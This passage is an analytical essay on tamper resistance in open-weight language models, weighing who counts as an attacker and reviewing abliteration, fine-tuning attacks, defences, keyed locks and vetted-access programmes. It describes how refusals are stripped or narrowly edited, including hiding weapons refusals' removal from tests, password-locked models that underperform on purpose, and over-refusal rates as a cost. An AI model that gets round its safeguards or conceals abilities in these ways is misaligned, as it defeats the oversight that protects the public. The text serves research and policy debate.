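Computer security has dealt with this problem for decades by defining attacks relative to a policy. Shirey's full definition of an attack is an intentional act by which someone tries to evade security services and violate a system's security policy. That policy is a set of rules for protecting the system, and it can differ from one system to another. In *Security Policies*, Anderson, Stajano and Lee survey the main kinds and stress that "security" may mean very different things in different contexts. For example, staff might call a network insecure because it lets managers read everyone's email, which their employer might consider a security feature.

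Shirey also distinguishes breaches from harm. He rejects a definition of a security incident as an "adverse event", partly because an incident can happen without doing any harm. An intruder who gets into a server, looks around and leaves has broken the rules even if nobody is worse off. Research on tampering usually doesn't make this distinction, and uses a list of harmful requests to define what breaks the rules.

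The same approach would work for open-weight models. A policy *P* would specify which modifications and which requests count in the usual definition of robustness, and a claim of robustness would become "robust under *P*". Legitimacy would then be an explicit part of the definition, and readers could argue about it.

Suppose the developer's policy forbids the model from explaining exploits to anyone, while the firm's policy lets the model explain them to its analysts but requires every other refusal to remain. In the 100-prompt example, the fine-tune breaks the developer's policy because the model now answers 27 of the 30 cybersecurity prompts. It complies with the firm's policy because the model still answers only 3 of the other 70. Both verdicts are correct, and they don't contradict each other because they apply different policies.

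Researchers already do something like this without saying so. If a test takes its categories from four companies' acceptable use policies, a model that passes it is robust under something like those policies. The policies may be sensible for products that millions of strangers use, but the hospital and the security firm never adopted them, and headlines about the result usually leave them out.

The weakness in this approach is that anyone can write a policy. The fraudster could write one that requires the model to help with everything, and under that policy his changes would not be an attack. Stating a policy makes a claim clear, but it doesn't give the policy authority over other people.

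This is seldom difficult in ordinary computer security, because the server has a clear owner. If Yasmin's employer owns the records system, the employer's rules apply, not hers. With published weights, ownership is divided. The developer made the model, the security firm owns the computer and has permission to change its copy, and a government has power over both if they are in its territory. Shirey records several definitions of a security policy. One, from the X.509 standard for digital certificates, refers to rules "laid down by an authority", which doesn't help much when several parties claim to be that authority.

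Researchers also have no industry-wide policy to borrow. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found no common standard for when developers should release advanced models openly. One company could publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. The dispute over who should set the policy is therefore substantive, and no definition can settle it.

What a policy can specify is also limited in practice if researchers want to test compliance with it. Bishop and colleagues use a hierarchy of four levels. The highest is an ideal policy, which takes account of the person and the purpose. Below it, in order, are the policy a system can feasibly express, the policy administrators configure, and what people can actually do on the system, including through its flaws. An insider threat exists wherever someone can do more at a lower level than a higher one allows.

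For a published model, the gap between an ideal policy and a rule that can be tested is about as wide as it could be. An ideal policy might let the firm's analysts relax the cybersecurity refusals to protect their clients but forbid the fraudster to do the same. A test that examines only weights and answers can check cruder rules, such as that nobody should be able to relax those refusals easily. An evaluator may have good reasons to adopt that rule, but classing the firm as an attacker under it doesn't establish that the firm did wrong, because weights and answers don't show who made the change.

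### Are there harms that nearly everyone agrees about?

Perhaps who sets the policy matters less where almost everybody would choose the same one. Hardly anyone defends a right to make a model produce child sexual abuse material or give usable help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people. Even Abliteration.ai and Muah.AI, which profit from models that lack refusals, prohibit child sexual abuse content. An evaluator could list only these few harms and define an attack as any change that makes a model more willing to assist with them.

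This narrow definition handles the four changes better than the others do. Under it, neither the security firm nor the company that removed political refusals has attacked its model, provided that the refusals about weapons and child abuse survive the fine-tune. The hospital's accident counts as an attack only if it weakened refusals that the hospital would want to keep. Özcan and colleagues warn that standard evaluations often miss such accidental damage, so the hospital would probably want to be told about it.

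A definition based on content alone would still count some safety evaluations as attacks. In its own safety test, OpenAI deliberately made gpt-oss-120b more willing to help with biological threats, one of the harms everyone agrees about. An exception for controlled tests whose results stay private seems right, but the definition would then also depend on who does the testing and how.

A more serious problem is that the list doesn't cover the fraudster, because scam scripts are neither child abuse material nor weapons of mass destruction. Nearly everyone agrees that fraud is wrong too, but that isn't enough reason to add it to the list unless they also agree that a model should refuse to write about it. A bank that trains its staff to recognise scam calls needs realistic scripts, and so does a fraud investigator. Adding more crimes to the list would therefore mean including more requests that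 honest people also make.

Items on the list raise the same difficulty to different degrees. Child sexual abuse material is the clearer case, because there are very few honest reasons to want a model to produce it. Related subjects are more contested. A careless evaluator could label as harmful survivors' writing about abuse, social workers' training to recognise it and teenagers' questions about sex. But the material itself is fairly easy to distinguish from these.

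Almost everyone agrees that nobody should build a biological weapon, but many of the questions a model might refuse also arise in ordinary science. A question about what makes a virus spread more easily might come from a vaccine researcher, a public-health laboratory or a terrorist. Scientists call such work dual-use research, because the same result can serve protection or harm. Agreement is strong about refusing complete instructions for making a weapon, but it weakens as the questions move back towards methods and background knowledge. A determined person might need several of those earlier answers more than the final one.

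So agreement can support a definition for a small core of cases, and a developer would be wrong to leave those cases unprotected just because philosophers can find exceptions. But the definition still depends on a policy, even if very few people would dispute it, and evaluators can't use that agreement to justify everything else they choose to test. For example, HarmBench tests whether models refuse requests for song lyrics as well as for help with biological weapons, and the consensus about biological weapons doesn't justify refusing to provide lyrics.

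### What does a claim of robustness need to state?

A measurement can be neutral, since people who disagree about the legitimacy of every modifier in this section could run the same fine-tune and get the same result. But a claim that a model is robust against attack can't be neutral in this way, because it depends on a policy about which changes the safeguards should prevent. Anyone who makes the claim should state that policy along with the result.

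The developer of the model in the 100-prompt example could briefly report that, after a given amount of fine-tuning on given data, the model answered no more than 3 of the 70 prompts on subjects other than cybersecurity. It could add that it did not try to protect the cybersecurity refusals because it expects security firms to change them. A critic who thinks this reckless would know what to object to. If the developer published only an overall score, the critic would have to infer from the list of prompts what the developer had tried to protect, and might never learn that it had left out cybersecurity on purpose.

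Such statements could become boilerplate, as privacy notices have. A developer could name a policy so vague that it rules nothing out. Reporting results for each category would make this harder, because readers could compare what the developer said it was protecting with the refusals that survived.

A developer that hardened its model's political refusals might accurately report that thousands of training steps failed to make the model discuss a banned protest. If the developer described this only as "tamper resistance", it would look like an achievement in safety research. If the developer also stated the policy, readers who reject that policy could accept the measurement and still say that the people trying to change the model were right.

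## What does resistance to attackers cost legitimate modifiers?

Tamper resistance can disadvantage legitimate modifiers in two ways. The hardened model may be less useful even before anyone modifies it, and the small changes they want may then be harder to make. Researchers usually report something about the first problem and much less about the second, which probably affects a careful hospital more than a fraudster who doesn't mind damaging the model's other abilities.

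### Does refusal have one source or several?

A language model processes a request as long lists of numbers called activations. A direction is a particular pattern in these numbers, which can be stronger or weaker at any moment. Abliteration grew out of a 2024 study, which Young recounts in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026). In that study, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction largely controlled refusal in the 13 chat models they examined. Strengthening it made the models refuse, while suppressing it stopped them from refusing and left most of their other behaviour unchanged.

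Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found that several directions influence refusal. They also found that changing one direction can alter the effect of another even when the two are at right angles, which is usually a sign that they are unrelated. Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Young cites a study in which adjusting distinct refusal directions had nearly identical effects, which suggests that an editor may not need to adjust them all.

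Having several refusal directions could make it harder or easier to change one refusal. It would be harder if the directions were backups, each able to trigger a refusal on any subject, because the modifier would have to deal with all of them. It would be easier if different directions were more involved in different subjects. A modifier could then, in principle, change the direction more involved in hacking and leave the one more involved in violence alone. Distributed refusal, which rests on several redundant mechanisms, is the backup arrangement.

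### How do defences keep a model refusing?

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, found that four different kinds of jailbreak shifted a model's activations in much the same way, away from refusal. When they restored the refusal direction to its usual strength, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working. Their defence, ReFAT, disables that direction while the model processes harmful requests in training and teaches it to refuse anyway, so it has to learn other ways of recognising harm.

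According to Young, ReFAT cut the success rate of attacks that suppress the refusal direction from 53% to 10% on Llama-3-8B. Yu and colleagues report that the model kept general abilities such as question answering. They were mainly concerned with people who write clever prompts, though, and a model can keep those abilities while becoming harder for its new owner to adjust.

Models usually refuse in a short stock sentence, which gives an editor a compact target. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) describes extended-refusal training, which teaches models to give a neutral overview of the topic, then refuse, then explain their ethical reasons. Three small models trained this way had refusal scores of 100% before abliteration and 90.9% to 96.7% after it. Young reports falls of 70 to 80% for ordinary models.

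The edit still lowered the score of the smallest of the three models, with 1.5 billion weights, from 59.6% to 54.4% on MMLU, a general knowledge test. A well-meaning modifier who tried abliteration on it would get a slightly worse model that refused almost as often as before.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested five defences that other researchers had built to resist fine-tuning. Abliteration got harmful answers to 99% of their prompts from an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and to between 79% and 98% from the versions with defences. These figures somewhat overstate the attack's success, because a prompt counted as a success if any of up to 96 differently tuned edits worked on it. The result still extends TamperBench's finding, that defences largely fail, to abliteration.

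The defence Abliteration-Resistant Tuning (ART) repeatedly abliterates a copy of the model during training and adjusts the original so that the abliterated copy gives worse answers to harmful requests. ART lowered the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49% on Google's small Gemma3-1B and from 99% to 65% on Llama. Fine-tuning succeeded about 77% of the time with or without ART.

ART also made Gemma3-1B refuse 11% of ordinary, harmless instructions, up from none, though Kuo and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can miscount them. They call the loss of usefulness modest, and their score for answer quality barely fell. But 11% is close to the rate at which models refused the student defenders' security questions. A defence like this gives people more mistaken refusals to correct and makes at least one way of correcting them less effective.

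This drawback isn't inevitable. Mistaken refusals fell from 13.5% to 5% when Kuo and colleagues added ART to a Gemma model that already had TAR, which trains models against simulated fine-tuning attacks. But TAR lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4%, and that loss affects everyone who downloads such a model, including people who never wanted to change it.

Later results are mixed. In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) tried to disguise the refusal direction to make it harder for an editor to find. On Llama-3-8B, the refusal score after abliteration was only 2.16 points higher with the disguise than without it, and the disguise lowered the MMLU score by less than half a point. On Gemma-2-9B, the refusal score was 14.70 points higher, but the model lost more of its usefulness and its rate of harmful output stayed about the same.

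*INSEP* (2026) compares seven defences and proposes one of its own. It criticises earlier methods for protecting refusal against only one estimate of the refusal direction. The model's activations still separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and an editor can use that separation to change refusals. INSEP's defence blurs the separation, which would probably also remove a useful signal for a security firm trying to find only the part of refusal that concerns hacking.

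Young compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that the newer model's refusals were not always harder to remove. The result depended on the pair and the kind of edit.

### What does redundancy do to an edit?

A toy calculation shows why these defences affect everyone. Suppose a model has *k* mechanisms, any one of which is enough to make it refuse, and an edit disables each of them with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The edit works only if it disables all of them, so refusal survives with probability:

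1 − 0.9^*k*

That comes to 10% with one mechanism and 41% with five, whether a hospital or a fraudster makes the single attempt.

The fraudster's and the hospital's chances differ if the fraudster keeps trying or the hospital has to be careful. If the fraudster's attempts are independent, refusal with five mechanisms survives five attempts only about 1% of the time. If each mechanism the hospital changes has an 80% chance of leaving the model's refusals on other subjects intact, the hospital succeeds without affecting those refusals with probability (0.9 × 0.8)^*k*.

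| Number of mechanisms | Refusal survives one edit | Refusal survives five edits | A narrow change works first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Less than 0.01% | 72% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.1% | 37% |
| 5 | 41% | 1.2% | 19% |
| 10 | 65% | 12% | 4% |

Going from one mechanism to five cuts the fraudster's chance of succeeding on a single attempt by about a third, from 90% to 59%, and the hospital's by nearly three quarters, from 72% to 19%.

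The probabilities are invented, and real mechanisms need not be independent. If all five always fail together, they are no better than one, and refusal survives 10% of the time. Whatever the dependence between them, refusal can't survive more than 50% of the time, because the five 10% chances add up to 50%. The hospital's disadvantage also depends on the mechanisms being backups for one another. If each covered a different subject, the hospital might need to change only one.

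Kuo and colleagues' results suggest that trying more edits does help an attacker. They tested SEAM, a defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning wreck the model. One edit chosen at random got harmful answers to 4% of the prompts in one test set. Twenty edits got 49% between them, and all 96 got 96%. An attacker needn't try many edits on each new prompt, since a single edit picked by testing on other prompts got 84%.

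The hospital could run the same search, but it would have more to check than a fraudster, who can stop as soon as a version writes his scam scripts. The hospital has to confirm that each promising version still refuses everything it should and still answers medical questions correctly.

### Which cost do researchers measure?

A hardened model might lose the ability to learn harmless tasks. Researchers have at least considered this problem, in Rosati and colleagues' trainability condition and in later work on immunisation. A hospital could look at results from this work before choosing a model to train on its local abbreviations.

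A model might instead become unable to unlearn one mistaken refusal. It could learn the abbreviations and still refuse to discuss benzodiazepine doses after every reasonable attempt to correct it. A standard test of tamper resistance could score this as a success for the defence. Kuo and colleagues, for example, measure how often ART makes a model refuse harmless instructions, but not how much work it would take to correct those refusals.

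Some of the closest evidence comes from *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), which tests models on court work such as translation and summarising, where they have to describe terrible things accurately. Abliteration reduced the share of summaries that sanitised the material from 12.3% to 3.7% and eliminated mistaken refusals on a standard set of safe prompts. But attacks on the edited model with harmful requests succeeded 55.5% of the time, up from 14.5%. Its score on a truthfulness test also fell by 7.1 points, although its general abilities hardly changed.

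A court might accept that trade-off for a model that only its own staff can use, but it would be a bad one for a public service. The figures come from a blunt edit, and they don't measure how much harder the same correction would be on a hardened model.

A researcher could measure how much a defence hinders legitimate modifiers by comparing an ordinary model with a hardened version of it. They would choose 50 questions that both wrongly refuse and count the training examples each model needs before it answers them with its other refusals intact. If the ordinary model needed 100 examples and the hardened one 2,000, the correction would take twenty times as many examples with the defence in place. A developer could publish that ratio beside the number of harmful training steps the model withstands, and a hospital could then compare models on both.

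### Can a modifier relax only the cybersecurity refusals?

Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) claim in *Not All Refusals Are Equal* to have made a change of this kind to Kimi K2, an open-weight model with about a trillion weights. All three work for Cracken AI, which wants a model for authorised attacks on computer systems, so they have a commercial interest in the result and a plausible need for it. They measured the model's refusals before and after the edit, both on their own prompts and on prompts from established tests.

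| Subject of the harmful request | Refusals on the company's prompts | Refusals on established tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity or cybercrime | 100% → 7% | 88% → 51% |
| Misinformation | 100% → 88% | 98% → 74% |
| Illegal goods or activities | 100% → 56% | 91% → 85% |
| Explicit content | 100% → 100% | Not tested |
| Violence | 100% → 75% | Not tested |
| Privacy violation | 100% → 44% | Not tested |
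| Chemical or biological | Not tested | 100% → 88% |
| Harassment or bullying | Not tested | 88% → 74% |
| Copyright | Not tested | 50% → 40% |

The edited model is much more selective than the public "uncensored" versions of Kimi K2, which refuse between 0 and 20% of requests on every subject. So it is possible, at least for this model, to relax one kind of refusal more than the others. But the edited model also stopped refusing more than half of the privacy violations on the company's list and, on the established tests, six of the 50 chemical and biological requests. These results contradict the claim by Hadetskyi and colleagues that such a change is achievable "without compromising other ethical boundaries".

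The benefit was smaller on the established tests too, where the model still refused about half of the cybercrime requests. Hadetskyi and colleagues noticed that the model complied most readily with requests like the ones they had used to design the edit. They detected refusals by matching phrases, so the figures don't show whether the new answers were any good.

The edits worked less well on most of the 24 models tested. Some lost refusals on every subject, and others hardly changed. On average, an edit aimed at cybersecurity reduced refusals of misinformation requests by 22.3 percentage points and refusals of cybercrime requests by only 15.5.

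Mistral-Large was among the models the narrow edit didn't work on. According to Hadetskyi and colleagues, other tools can still remove its refusals, but they remove them on all subjects. As in the toy calculation, a security firm that wants to keep most of a model's safeguards can be blocked, while someone who wants to remove all of them can still succeed.

Refusals on some subjects may also be easier to change separately than others. The researchers measured how similar the directions associated with refusals on different subjects were in five models, where 1 means identical. Cybersecurity scored between 0.56 and 0.70 against the other subjects, while illegal goods and violence scored 0.94. A charity that wanted franker answers about illegal drugs might therefore struggle to get them without also weakening refusals about violence. The comparison had no medical category, so it's unclear where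 questions about doses or self-harm would fall.

A narrow edit isn't necessarily well intentioned. Hadetskyi and colleagues cite other researchers who suppressed small models' refusals about weapons of mass destruction while preserving their other refusals. Such a model would look safe on any test that omitted that subject.

An edit that changed only the intended refusals could still affect other behavior. Hadetskyi and colleagues tested general ability with MMLU and found almost no damage. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested for changes in judgment instead. It compared how ordinary and abliterated versions of two models, from the Gemma and Qwen families, predicted whether 60 Polish shares would rise or fall over 18 separate weeks. The task has nothing to do with refusals, and the ordinary models never refused in 10,800 decisions.

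The abliterated models were more optimistic than the originals but no better at picking shares. Given the same evidence, the Gemma version predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the Qwen version 7.4 points more often. Both used fewer words expressing uncertainty when they had to criticise their own decisions. The edit did not consistently raise confidence, though. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen's average confidence rose by 0.109 and Gemma's fell by 0.008.

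This is a draft by an independent researcher who used one task, in one language, and took both edited models from the same publisher. Gemma's loss of confidence is also tiny. The shift towards optimism is harder to dismiss, because Fafuła had predicted it and it appeared in both model families. He tested general removal of refusals, so a narrower edit may not have the same side effects. But the study does show why a good score on a knowledge test isn't enough to rule out side effects. A hospital that abliterated its model would want to know whether the model had become less likely to mention doubt about a diagnosis.

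Deployers who download someone else's edited model also risk ordinary faults in the file. The Gemma file came with an outdated template for formatting prompts, which garbled Fafuła's instructions. He noticed only because he checked the exact text that reached the model, and he had to discard that model's results and collect them again.

### What if the model never learned the subject?

Filtering the training text avoids relying on refusals. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with dual-use biology in models with 6.9 billion weights. Their simplest filter discarded about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training, and filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related scientific text, more than ten times what defences added after training could withstand. They saw no loss of unrelated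 abilities in the filtered models.

Biologists are most likely to notice the missing knowledge. The test for dangerous knowledge in the models covers bioterrorism, but it also includes questions about which viral vectors are good at transferring genes into cells. O'Brien and colleagues describe the test material as a fairly harmless proxy for truly dangerous information. A gene-therapy laboratory could want this knowledge, and removing the model's refusals wouldn't supply it.

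The laboratory could give the model its own papers to read. The filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. An attacker could do the same, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can search for the information could read it without a model.

They found that a second defence, circuit breaking, closed this gap. It disrupts the model's internal processing of a chosen subject, so the model does badly on that subject even when the prompt contains the answer. Adding circuit breaking would therefore block the laboratory's easiest workaround too. It would not stop the most determined attackers, because none of the defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant passages.

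Legitimate modifiers and attackers could both try to teach a model a subject that was filtered out of its training data, but good training data are expensive. The biology material that O'Brien and colleagues used is part of a larger set of data and tests that cost over $200,000 to make. A virology laboratory probably has better access to suitable papers than a lone terrorist, but a state weapons programme may have better access than either. Filtering therefore favours people with money and expertise, only some of whom are legitimate modifiers.

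Filtering a model's pretraining data helps people who later modify the model for harmless reasons. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the missing knowledge didn't return, whereas the same training quickly undid circuit breaking. A hospital could teach a filtered model its abbreviations without accidentally giving the model knowledge of bioweapons. But that training could still weaken the model's refusal to write scam scripts, which filtering doesn't protect.

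In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) aim to stop a model from learning a forbidden subject after its release. Their definition of a successful attack is close to the usual one, but they measure the model's ability in that subject instead of its compliance. They call a model "preemptively unlearned" if no attack of a given kind succeeds and the defence hasn't reduced the model's ordinary ability too much.

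They argue that existing unlearning methods suppress what a model says but leave open the internal routes through which training could change it. In one experiment, a model treated with such a method scored 0.032 on a measure of how much forbidden material someone could extract from it, and 0.257 after training on new facts. Their own method tries to find and close those routes before release, and they report that it is more resistant than the older methods.

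The definition requires a model to keep its ordinary abilities at release, but has no equivalent of Rosati and colleagues' trainability condition. A model could satisfy the definition and still be unable to learn harmless subjects close to the forbidden one. The developer also decides what to forbid. Li and colleagues' examples of misuse include generating explicit content, so a developer who followed their list could prevent a novelist from teaching a model to write sex scenes.

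### Who bears the cost?

A persistent attacker can avoid some of the damage that editing does to a model. Kuo and colleagues note that he can keep two copies, sending harmful requests to the edited copy and everything else to the original. It then hardly matters to him if the edit makes the model worse at ordinary work. A hospital could also keep two copies, but its sensitive questions are part of its ordinary work. A doctor asking about a dose needs the edited copy to be as good at medicine as the original.

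Attackers can also share the cost, because only one of them has to strip the refusals from a hardened model and publish the result. A change to a few clinical refusals suits fewer people, so each small deployer may have to pay for its own. Hospitals could share the cost too if, for example, a national health service commissioned one carefully tested version and distributed it to all of them. A harm-reduction charity with unusual needs might still have to pay for its own version.

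There is a reasonable case for using these defences even though they hinder legitimate modifiers. Many people who would misuse a model aren't persistent, and a defence that defeats the most popular tool would stop some of them. Legitimate users can often try another model or better instructions before they change the weights. A developer who trusted its defences might also publish a model it would otherwise have kept closed, and an open-weight model that is hard to modify may be more useful to a hospital than no weights at all.

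The case for resistance is strongest for refusals to help with weapons that could kill thousands of people, where even a delay is valuable and few deployers need franker answers. It is much weaker for refusals about drug doses, self-harm and malware analysis, because attackers can usually find a less resistant model and these are among the refusals that small deployers have most reason to correct.

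## Could a model accept changes from some people and refuse them from others?

An open-weight model can't check who is changing it. Fine-tuning and abliteration are calculations that a program performs on a file of numbers, and whoever has the file chooses the program. A developer could ship the weights with a script that requires a hospital's registration number, but a fraudster could delete the script or open the file with other software. The same script works for a closed model because the check runs on the developer's computer, where users can't edit it.

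The model also can't identify who is using it, because it receives only what the user types. The proposed workarounds all depend on something outside the published file, such as a secret key or an office that vets applicants.

### How much is a stated purpose worth?

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism ran a pilot study of how much a user's stated purpose changes what models will do. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to requests for help with terrorism. It asked for the same technical content with a stated wish to cause harm, with no stated purpose, and as a researcher. Changing only the purpose from harm to research raised compliance from 17% to 42%.

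The pilot covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list, so a fuller test might find a different gap. Each test was also a single question, and somebody who kept trying would probably get more help. Two of the models were stripped versions that complied with 89% and 100% of requests, so a cover story could hardly have raised those rates.

A claim is good evidence only if honest people make it much more often than dishonest ones. Suppose 90% of real researchers mention their research and 10% of terrorists pretend to be researchers. The claim then multiplies the odds that the person is honest by nine. If the trick becomes well known and 80% of terrorists use it, the claim multiplies those odds by only about 1.1. True claims can fail too. The student defenders said they were authorised and still met refusals.

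### Can a secret key lock part of a model?

A developer could give a key only to people it had vetted, so having the key would be better evidence of authorization than a user's claim. The simplest kind of key is a password in the prompt. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) trains models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt begins and ends with a set sentence, by default "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" But El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, point out that fine-tuning on a few demonstrations recovers the locked ability, so an attacker who has the weights doesn't need the password.

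*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) uses a special marker at the start of the model's answer, where the server's software can write but a user's message can't. A user who pastes the marker into a question gets a refusal. This could work for a company that offers its model through an API, but someone who downloads the weights also runs the server software and can insert the marker.

El Feghali and colleagues instead hide an ability in the arrangement of the weights. Their key lists which weights to swap with which, affecting about 5% of the model. In one experiment, a model with 180 million weights memorised 400 invented biographies. It reproduced all of them perfectly after the swaps, but none without the key. The researchers then simulated an attacker by fine-tuning the public version on half of the biographies. After 100 passes through that half, the model still reproduced none of the others. Applying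 only 90% of the key also recovered almost nothing.

These are good results for very small models. The largest had 650 million weights, and the researchers don't prove that a cleverer attack would fail. The lock protects information the attacker doesn't have, but he can still train the model on his own data. In the experiment, he taught the model his half of the biographies as easily as he could have taught an unlocked model.

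The developer would vet people and hand out the keys. For a model with 100 billion weights, the researchers estimate that a key would be about 266 kibibytes, small enough to email or leak easily. A leaked key would unlock every copy of that model, and the developer couldn't replace the key for copies people already had. Several levels, each with its own key, would limit the damage, because a key to a lower level doesn't unlock the higher ones.

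Other researchers try to restrict further training, which comes closest to a model that accepts changes only from some people. Earlier defences made models bad at a forbidden task, but only until someone fine-tuned them. *SOPHON* (2024) aimed to restrict that fine-tuning for chosen tasks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, try to hinder unauthorised fine-tuning for any task. They train 70% of the weights and leave the rest at their starting values, then publish all the weights without revealing which were trained. Ordinary fine-tuning changes both groups of weights and works less well. An authorised user gets a list of the trained weights and changes only those.

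In one test, a model had to decide whether a sentence answered a question. Fine-tuning raised an ordinary model's accuracy from 51% to 79%, but a protected model's only from 51% to 64%. People with the list generally got better results than people without it. But these models were also small, and the researchers tested them on ordinary language tasks, not on refusals or abliteration. They argue that attackers couldn't work out the list, but this depends on attackers not knowing what share of the weights it covers, and the paper recommends 70%.

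This lock would also block many people who have no interest in changing refusals. A hospital that wanted to teach a model its local abbreviations would have to ask the developer for the list. Wang and colleagues want the lock not only for safety but also to stop users from profiting from cheap adaptations of someone else's model. The list doesn't limit what its holder can teach the model, so if it leaked, a fraudster could use it as effectively as the hospital.

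### Could vetted users get a more permissive version?

Developers of closed models already do this for cybersecurity. In February 2026, OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme with automated identity checks for individuals. In April it added more access levels and a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for the highest levels. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models do to verifying who gets access. Vetted users still face some limits. CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained its November model for security testers to be more cautious about users' intent.

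Anthropic expanded a similar programme in October 2026. Its announcement, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), says the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". Vetted customers can apply for three levels of access with fewer blocks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives results from a test in which Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt each of ten simulated cyber operations five times under each set of safeguards.

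| Access | Who may qualify | Attempts that met a block | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Any customer | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense | Security teams, and individuals with a record of reporting flaws | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team | Organisations' own red teams and security testing firms | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The Red Team success rate of 68% is nearly the same as the 67.6% that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports for the model with no safeguards. Anthropic still blocks some actions at this level, such as deploying ransomware, but nothing in the test triggered those blocks. For most attack work, safety at this level therefore depends on Anthropic approving the right people and monitoring what they do.

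The third level, Specialized Access, has the fewest blocks and is for organisations that test systems such as power grids and flight controls. Anthropic and the US government review applicants together, which could deter a grid operator in a country that distrusts Washington. Individual researchers can't get Red Team Access at all. Even Defense Access takes a few days to approve, which is too long for a company in Hugging Face's position if it applies only after discovering a break-in. Most participants must also let Anthropic retain their data, so a hospital might have to choose between access and keeping its records private.

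*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes similar levels and would give the fullest access to major software makers and security companies, partly because their good security makes their logins harder to steal. If someone does steal a login, the developer can cancel it. Favouring these companies is sensible, but a small clinic with poor security would probably get less help than a company that already defends itself well. Checks on users also distinguish such programmes from Abliteration.ai, which launched without robust identity verification.

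A developer of open-weight models could publish a cautious version and keep a fuller one for vetted users. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) do this with models made up of many sub-networks called experts, only a few of which process each piece of text. They add new experts, train the model so that hazardous knowledge collects in them, and remove them before release. With a further clean-up, this lowered the accuracy of one of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models from 83.2% to 32.4% on a test of hazardous biology where guessing would score 25%.

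Someone who downloads the public version doesn't get the extra experts. When Jin and colleagues trained that cut-down model directly on general material, its score rose to 63.0%. They emphasise a lower figure, 42.8%, which they got by training with the extra experts still attached and removing them afterwards. Their method still did better than the best rival method, whose score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, but a stranger could recover much more than the 42.8% suggests, even without trying to teach the model biology.

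Removing the experts also removes some ordinary medical knowledge from the public version. Biology and health account for 15% of the questions in MMLU, but 57 to 75% of the drop in the models' scores. Doctors would therefore have good reason to apply for the full version.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) train models from the start with removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. The four modules allow 16 combinations, so in principle a virology laboratory could get the virology module without the cybersecurity one. They tested models with up to 5 billion weights, and they accept that clean separation may be impossible where useful and dangerous abilities overlap. Separation can also harm the version that keeps everything. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) uses a related method,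 and with its default settings that version never became very capable in the restricted subject.

A key or a removable module does little to prevent scam scripts. To write one, a model needs fluent English and some idea of how banks talk to their customers, and any useful public version will have both. The same goes for frank conversation about self-harm. These methods work much better for specialised knowledge such as virology.

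If a vetted hospital downloads the full version, a single leak makes it another open-weight model, and the developer can't cancel the leaked copy as it could a stolen login. If the developer keeps the full version on its servers, the hospital has to send its notes there. *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (2025) describes a possible compromise, in which a protected model runs only inside a "guardian" that enforces the model owner's rules. One kind of guardian is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that is meant to keep even the computer's owner from interfering with what runs there. The model could then run in the hospital while the developer decided who used it. But the hospital would no longer have an open-weight model in the usual sense, and the method can't protect weights that are already public.

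### Could each deployer set its own refusals?

A developer could leave many refusals out of the weights and let deployers add a separate filter. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that classify text according to a policy the deployer writes. The deployer supplies the policy along with each text, and its own software then blocks the text or lets it through. A hospital could write a policy that permits questions about overdoses and forbids scam scripts, and could change those rules by editing the policy. Its clinical safety board could review the policy far more easily than a change to billions of weights.

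The filters in OpenAI's cyber programme are also separate from the model, but OpenAI decides who gets fewer refusals, whereas with gpt-oss-safeguard the deployer decides. The hospital could link the filter to its staff logins and apply different rules to doctors and visitors. This approach has no secret key to leak and doesn't require the developer's permission, although a small charity might struggle to pay for a second model or test its policy properly.

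However, a filter can only block answers, so if the published model refuses questions about doses, the hospital still has to change the weights. The arrangement therefore works only if the developer publishes a model that refuses very little, and a fraudster can run that model without a filter.

A developer might reasonably compromise by training the model to refuse requests about weapons and child abuse, and leaving medicine and malware analysis to the filter. This would help criminals only slightly, because they already have many uncensored models, and hospitals and security firms would not need the crude editing tools.

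### What can detecting a modified model add?

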